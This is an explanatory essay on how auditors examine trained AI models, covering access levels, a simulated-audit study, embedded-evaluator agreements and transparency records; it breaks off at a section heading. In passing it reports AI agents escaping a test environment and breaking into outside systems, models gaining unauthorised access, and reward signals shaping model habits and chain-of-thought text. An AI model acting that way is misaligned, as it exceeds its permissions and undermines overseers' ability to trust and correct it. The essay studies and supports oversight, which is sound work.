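# How auditors come to understand trained models they did not build

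## What an auditor faces in a trained model

AI auditing is the structured examination of an AI system to find its risks and check its developer's claims about it. Most such systems today are built around a trained model, which is a file of numbers, often billions of them, that an optimisation process adjusted until the outputs scored well. No design document explains why those numbers produce the model's behaviour. An auditor can list what the model did on a set of tests without knowing much about it. To predict what it will do next month, or explain why it failed, the auditor has to understand something other people made, sometimes people who have since left the developer.

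### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces that engineers call tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A long chain of multiplications and additions leads from the one to the other. The learned numbers in that chain, which stay the same whatever the text, are the weights. Training is the search for good weights, and it starts from random ones. A program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really followed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the true token likelier. In symbols, each step tries to lower the loss

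$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the training stages for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The team first pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages and academic papers. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. The team ran the middle stage twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights into one, which would be hard to guess from the finished model.

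A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes the usual first step, supervised fine-tuning, which uses curated pairs of an instruction and a good response. The Olmo team followed this with preference tuning, on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or another model. Developers decide what earns a high score, but training strengthens any habit that raises the score, including habits they did not intend.

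### What remains afterwards

Training always leaves behind the final weights. The developer may also have kept checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training data, the code, the logs and the results of internal tests. Running the model on an input produces activations, the intermediate numbers computed for that input, which are lost unless someone records them.

The Olmo team published nearly all of this, including the exact mix of pretraining text and the nine-trillion-token pool they drew it from. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe similar releases, with separate weights for each major stage, so an outsider can, for instance, compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

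Most auditors get less. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 language-model releases and classed 27 as open weights, with limited access to anything from development. Only the other 14 came with training code and enough information about the data to support outside reproduction. This selected sample excludes models whose developers don't release the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports 48 training runs with public recipes and test results but no public weights, so anyone who wants to study those models has to train them again.

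An auditor who has a model's weights but no records of its training can be misled about where its abilities came from. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments on models with undisclosed training data, where spurious rewards worked as well as correct ones. Contamination can produce this result, because if the earlier training data already contained the test questions, almost any further training may bring out the answers. An auditor with only the weights would be inclined to credit the reinforcement learning.

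### Why reading the code does not settle it

Suppose a lender's software has a line of code, written by a programmer, that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. A stranger can find the line, see what it does, and change 40 to 45, even if they never learn why the figure was 40. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued long ago that much of what programmers know about a program never appears in its text.

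A trained model has no line of code that specifies a given behaviour. Its builders wrote a training program and chose the data and objective, and the same program run on other data would have produced a model that behaves differently. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell as saying that a system's behaviour is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" in the code and the weights.

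Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to examine builders orally, without AI assistance, and to halt work on any contribution that the responsible people cannot explain. They would require deep understanding of the architecture, the implementation and the process, but only the industry's prevailing level of understanding of the root causes of model behaviour. So even in a proposal this strict about human comprehension, they accept the field's limited understanding of why models behave as they do, which may be the question an auditor cares about most. A complete set of records would not answer it either.

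### Missing knowledge

When an auditor asks something and gets no answer, the next step depends on whether anybody ever had one.

Sometimes even a model's developer doesn't know why it behaves as it does. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports the company's figures, which show that mentions of "goblin" rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had the data, the reward signals and its own staff, but it still had to investigate. It traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. An auditor could not have learned this by interviewing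 OpenAI's staff beforehand, because someone first had to work it out from the model and its training data.

Builders can also be wrong about basic facts of their own training process. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses some reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI in which the automated graders could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. A model rewarded for its visible reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, which would make the text unreliable as evidence for auditors. OpenAI found the error only after building a detector and scanning previous runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. If an auditor had asked either company about this earlier, the company would probably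 have given a false answer in good faith.

In other cases, people know the answer but have not written it down anywhere an outsider would look. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, and authors later sued over them. The two researchers who created the collections no longer worked at OpenAI, according to a press report carried by Ben's Bites. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited sworn testimony and other evidence of when the company had downloaded the data, who took part and how they did it. Some of that may also exist on paper, but the other side needed a witness to get it. Questioning people is the natural way to fill this kind of gap, as long as someone who remembers can still be reached.

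The same two collections are an example of records that existed but that an outsider could not get. OpenAI removed them from its systems in July 2022. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 and 2 datasets* (2025) quotes a March 2024 letter in which OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the company had not yet located copies and was gathering information about their composition as a possible substitute. OpenAI later recovered the collections and handed them over. One employee's raw download seems to be permanently lost. OpenAI told the court that, on the evidence so far, either nobody kept it at the time or nobody moved it when the company changed systems. The reasons for the removal remain secret because OpenAI treats them as confidential legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) reports that in February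 2026 a federal judge overturned an order to disclose the lawyers' messages to the plaintiffs.

### Access, and who has it

What an auditor can do about such gaps depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines several kinds of access, and later authors have largely kept its definitions. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (numbers that show how an output would change if a given weight changed) and permission to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output token. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, findings from internal tests, and technical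 help from the developer's staff.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as including everything that grey- and black-box access allow, and treats outside-the-box access as separate, since it may come with any of them or with none. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. That definition works when the investigator owns the model and has both anyway, but it works poorly in other cases. A person who downloads an open-weights model has full white-box access and may have hardly any records of its training, while outside readers of *Physics of Language Models* have training records for its 48 unreleased models but no white-box access to them.

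External auditors examine a model and report on it without being employed by its developer. This makes them independent, but they usually have little access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Serious incidents have not changed this much. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation at OpenAI, three researchers spent six days at its offices on seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could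 redact non-public information from their report. Some developers and researchers now favour embedded evaluators, external auditors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. This lets auditors examine a model in more depth, but at some risk to their independence.

A successor auditor takes over responsibility for examining a model after earlier staff or auditors have left. A successor who works for the developer is in nearly the opposite position to an outsider. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* names the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator, and an in-house successor likewise has the weights, whatever files survive, and months or years to study them. But the successor answers to the company under examination and may be unable to question the people who made the choices behind the model. The successor also inherits earlier conclusions,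 which take effort to doubt. Someone who takes over a model at an outside auditing firm may have both restricted access and absent predecessors.

### When an auditor understands a model

Both of them aim for a working understanding, which means the auditor can predict what the model does in new cases, say what causes the behaviour, and say what would change it. People often treat these abilities as one, because in ordinary software, reading the code once tends to provide all three. A small invented example shows how they differ.

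A lender uses a trained model that receives an applicant's income, home district and a dozen other facts, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The model approves everyone from the north of the city and refuses everyone from the south, but the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor has 1,000 past applications, 500 from each side. Of the northerners, 475 earn more than 40,000 a year, compared with only 25 of the southerners. The auditor reasonably proposes that the model approves people who earn more than 40,000. This rule is right about the 475 richer northerners and the 475 poorer southerners, and wrong about the other 50 applicants, so it matches 95 per cent of the decisions. It predicts the next month's decisions about as well, because those applicants come from the same districts.

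The explanation is still false, because the model does not use income. If the auditor raises the stated income of the 475 poorer southerners to 50,000 and changes nothing else, their rule predicts 475 new approvals, but the model gives none. The rule predicted well only because income and district were linked, and its predictions would fail if the lender opened branches in a city with poor northern suburbs.

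A standard fairness check would not have caught the mistake. One common measure, which Goyal and colleagues use in their experiments, is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions:

$\Delta = |\,E[f(x) \mid A=1] - E[f(x) \mid A=0]\,|$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $A$ marks the group. If men and women live in equal numbers on both sides of the city, the model approves half of each and the gap $\Delta$ is zero. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning is biased. Goyal and colleagues found that, for small classifiers, more queries and a larger estimating program improved the estimate of the gap more than deeper access did, but even a perfect estimate of $\Delta$ does not identify the input responsible.

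With a dozen or so inputs, a careful auditor could discover from outside that district decides the outcome by changing the district and holding the other inputs fixed. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way. Even in the simpler case, the auditor still wouldn't know how district came to decide the outcome. Perhaps the builders trained the model on the decisions of loan officers who used to turn southerners away, which only the training data or a former employee could confirm. The obvious repair, deleting the district field and training again, might fail if the new model learned the same pattern from the branch where each person applied.

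OpenAI had this last kind of trouble with goblins. It retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. They then rose in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. *Where the goblins came from* reports that a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This data was apparently a second source of the habit. To fix the problem in training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered such words out of the data.

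## Agreeing on access, time and scope

An external auditor first has to agree with the developer on a question and the models it concerns, then on what the auditor may see, how long they have, whom they may talk to, who pays, and what they may publish. A successor auditor on the developer's own staff settles most of this with a manager, but still needs approval. These terms limit the findings as much as the auditor's skill does. For example, someone with access only to the finished GPT-5.5 could have counted its mentions of goblins for weeks without learning about the fine-tuning examples that caused them.

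### How much access an audit needs

In 2024, Casper and colleagues observed that recent audits of the leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and argued that this was not enough. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to work out which change to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, while an auditor without them has to find such inputs by trial and error. Having the weights also lets an auditor study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it, which may bring out abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use. Outside-the-box access lets an auditor scrutinise how the developer built the model and aim tests at its likely weak points. Casper and colleagues thought that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risks of giving auditors this access small. They also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because a clean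 result means little to readers who don't know how thoroughly the auditor could examine the model.

This was mostly an argument about what each kind of access makes possible. It left open how much worse an auditor does without a given kind, and whether more queries or computing power could compensate. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure that in November 2026 by simulating audits.

In this method, the researcher first picks something to audit, such as a fairness gap, and a measure of the auditor's success, such as the average error in the estimated gap. They then build the simulated auditor, a small neural network called a probe, which takes in whatever an auditor could see of the target model and returns an estimate. Next, they choose which resources to vary, and train and score a probe for every combination of them. They repeat this over a range of probe designs, keep the best score for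 each combination, and draw curves through the combinations that score equally well.

Goyal and colleagues write a combination as $r = (\ell, n, p)$, where $\ell$ is the level of access, $n$ the number of queries and $p$ the number of parameters in the probe. They call the best score for that combination $P(r)$. If a curve of equal score joins a point with little access and many queries to a point with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score.

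They applied this to three tasks. "Hidden layers" in the table are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output, and the raw score is the number a classifier computes before turning it into a yes or no.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Does the reported response belong to the input that the auditor sent? | Is this reply a lie? |
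| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Access, least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
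| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access to the model's interior made little difference to estimates of the fairness gap. Seeing more of the interior reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees the outputs has the right kind of information and only needs more examples.

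A small calculation shows how far extra examples go. Suppose an auditor queries a model about equal numbers of men and women, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. With $n$ queries in total, each average rests on $n/2$ scores, and the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error) is

$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{n/2} + \frac{0.3^2}{n/2}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{n}}$

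That gives a standard error of 0.06 for 100 queries and 0.02 for 900. If the true gap is 0.05, an auditor with 100 queries can't tell it from zero, but with 900 it is two and a half standard errors from zero. The formula doesn't include activations. Having the weights would help mainly by letting the auditor run the model as often as they liked, and a developer can give the same help by raising the query limit.

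In the task with manipulated answers, by contrast, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The invented lender's model, for example, approves only people from the north of the city. When the auditor submits an applicant from the south, the developer, who wants the model to look fair, secretly runs a similar applicant from the north and reports "approve". The auditor cannot tell from that answer alone which applicant the model was given.

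Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, then the middle layer by almost nothing, and then the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The layer nearest the input plausibly keeps information about the input that later layers have lost, which for the lender would include the applicant's district. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

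Even with those gains, the average was only about 0.69, so the probes still missed a lot. A determined developer might also fake the activations, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer. An auditor who can run the model on their own machine avoids this problem, as long as the developer has handed over the right model.

In lie detection, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not fully make up for missing access. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes trained on 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

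Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources. But their simulated auditors also had advantages that real auditors lack. The fairness probes were trained on 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and the curves show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which somewhat overstates the probes' performance. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each. "Access" in these experiments means seeing activations. The researchers did not vary access to weights, training data, records or staff, which make up much of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

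So the 2024 argument mostly holds, except when a question concerns only a model's outputs and the developer reports them honestly. In that case, an auditor should probably use their bargaining power to get a higher query limit. Goyal and colleagues propose that auditing rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, so that the two sides have something to trade.

### How long it takes

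To learn why a model did something, and not just how often it does it, an auditor needs to query the model, consult staff and records, and have enough time to do so. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a plan for such work shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log every incident in which their agents clearly act against people's intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones.

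The investigators would establish which models took part and under what conditions, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR lists what they would need, including permission to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar episodes. Ideally someone would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

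The six-day outside inquiry at OpenAI that summer was much narrower. The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't rerun an episode with one thing changed, which is the obvious way to test an explanation.

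Testing even a single component can take longer than six days. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

Anthropic has agreed to terms closer to METR's plan. METR is to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic, the initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their own earlier search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

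### Working inside the developer

Inquiries like these start after something has gone wrong, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to be in place beforehand. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the laboratories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company's evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

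| Arrangement | People and time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Embedded staff for six weeks, from early December 2026 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
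| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Internal activity of models during training |

METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's six staff there have company hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Someone with this access can come across a document that nobody thought to mention and follow it up the same day.

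OpenAI instead gives each assessor what it considers necessary for an agreed task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of the kinds of material it offers: checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged, and records of changes OpenAI made during training.

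Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also covers models that try to subvert the alignment of their successors.

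The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are unusually clear because it published them itself. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw chains of thought. Transluce will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documentation, meaning the developer's written argument that a system is safe enough. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

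Agreeing that the report will list refused requests helps somewhat with the problem of missing records. An auditor working from an agreed list can only request what they already suspect exists, and the final report normally doesn't mention refusals. If it lists them, a later auditor at least knows where to start.

The scope of these agreements drew as much criticism as the access. Within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, METR may set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still has no agreed scope. The Substack newsletter thezvi welcomes the pilots as a start but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

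### Talking to staff

Apollo may talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

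Attestation has some value because employees can be wrong about their own company's training runs, as the accidental grading of chains of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, and because a formal statement gives the public something to hold the company to. The list of approved employees is harder to defend. An employee with something unwelcome to report may well not be on it, and will know that the company hears about any approach they make. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. These may be Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI promises both of them researchers "who can provide context".

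Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can request statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

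Employees may hesitate to talk even where the rules allow it. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi expects the firings to discourage others, whether or not they were justified. The three researchers see the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, although they are not neutral witnesses, since OpenAI had just fired them. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

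An engineer might tell Apollo why the team chose a certain reward, but OpenAI might not attest to the explanation. If the engineer then leaves, the explanation may survive only in notes that Apollo can't publish, and a successor may not be able to learn it.

### What the auditor may publish

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. UA.News reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's assessments and can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe the cuts in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

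METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

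This fits poorly with the narrow categories that the press reported in October. METR describes broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the post. Perhaps this assessment had separate terms, or the press reports overstated the limits on redaction. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently.

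METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had gone more smoothly in this respect. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different questions, so their subjects, as well as the depth of access, may explain the contrast. Still, auditors who see more confidential information will probably have more that they can't publish.

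OpenAI's agreements also allow redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Those models may need outside scrutiny most, since nobody outside the company can test them. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redaction.

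Developers may also want assessors to delay publishing their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of OpenAI's principles is that assessors should give the developer time to fix problems before publishing them. This is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing early could help an attacker.

### The developers' reasons and the question of independence

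Developers have reason to be cautious about access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even people who can only send queries have worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data, and trained cheaper models on its answers. Training data can include personal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

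Most of these reasons justify controlling what leaves the building more than what an auditor reads inside it. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office can examine customer data or training code without publishing either. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because METR's staff work with several competing developers and remember what they learned at each. Rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods can address some of that, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on both. Access to Slack is difficult to decide because internal chat mixes safety discussions with personnel matters and secrets unrelated to the audit, but people also use it to write down doubts that they never put in a formal document.

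Critics mainly complain that the companies under examination set the terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, though Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI are taking part voluntarily.

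Payment is a separate concern. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment. Anthropic, however, will pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet these criteria, but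 it still has an incentive to keep Anthropic as a client.

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still learn more about why a model behaves as it does than an assessor who stays at a distance, because it can watch the model change during training.

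OpenAI presents all four agreements as a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include more models and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, but they have not yet settled the details.

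## Reading the records and finding what is missing

After both sides agree on terms, the auditor usually starts with the design records, which include anything the developer wrote down while making the model. Reading takes less work than testing, and a good record can show which tests are worth running. But a record contains only what its author believed, or wanted readers to believe, so the auditor has to treat its statements as claims to check.

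### What each kind of record can answer

| Record | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | What the developer says the model is for, and which risks and limits it knows about | How the model behaves in cases the developer never tried |
| Dataset description | Which sources the developer used, how much of each, and how it filtered them | Which examples produced a given behaviour |
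| Training log | The order of the stages, the settings, and when a run failed or restarted | What the model learned as its loss fell |
| Code | How the program prepared inputs and scored answers | Whether this version of the code produced this model |
| Evaluation results | How often the model passed the developer's chosen tests | Why it failed, and whether it had seen the questions in training |
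| Decision notes | Why the builders chose one option over another | Whether their reasons were right |

A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model. A system card is usually longer and also covers the product around the model, including its safeguards. Outsiders are more likely to have these cards than other records, but staff write them for publication after most of the work is done. Logs and code are by-products of the work, so if a card and a log conflict, the auditor should usually trust the log.

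An accurate description can also be too coarse. Even a good summary of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would probably not have mentioned goblins, which OpenAI found by searching the individual examples.

Decision notes may be getting scarcer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Engineers record some of their reasons in the comments they leave when reviewing each other's code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. A successor auditor could inherit all the code for a training run without any human explanation of why it was written that way.

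### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. It is the index's third edition and has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are "upstream" indicators, which cover the data, computing power and methods used to build a model. One is whether the developer discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it describes the data well enough for an outsider to replicate it.

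The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports for six others from public sources. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled their differences by discussion. Each company could then challenge its scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points, to a final 40.69 out of 100.

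| Part of the index | Points available | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, computing power, methods) | 34 | 9.2 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Model (properties, tests, release) | 30 | 13.8 | 13 | 5 | 28 |
| Downstream (use, monitoring, policies) | 36 | 17.8 | 18 | 7 | 33 |

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and the other 12 companies averaged about 7. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. The only upstream fact that a large majority disclosed was who provided their computing power. Stanford CRFM's own summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that companies did poorly at disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contains. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test score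 comes from memorisation.

These scores measure what the public can see. An auditor with outside-the-box access may get much more, and a missing point doesn't mean that the record doesn't exist. A point can also mean less than it seems to. Several indicators ask only about the five largest sources, and a company can earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. (That is still useful to an auditor, who then knows whom to ask.)

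The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 indicators are new and the team made several others stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The models in this edition were the companies' flagships in May 2025, so the scores give little direct information about the newest ones.

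Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent, built on Claude 4, to search for information about the six companies that had not reported. On average, it found more than the human team on 13 indicators per company and less on 8. But on upstream indicators it found at most one extra item per company and missed as many as eight. The team thinks this is because the upstream information is in a few long documents that need close reading. Newer agents may do better. Still, auditors with six days and thousands of pages should probably read the data and training records themselves and leave the wider search to an agent.

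### What EU law requires developers to write down

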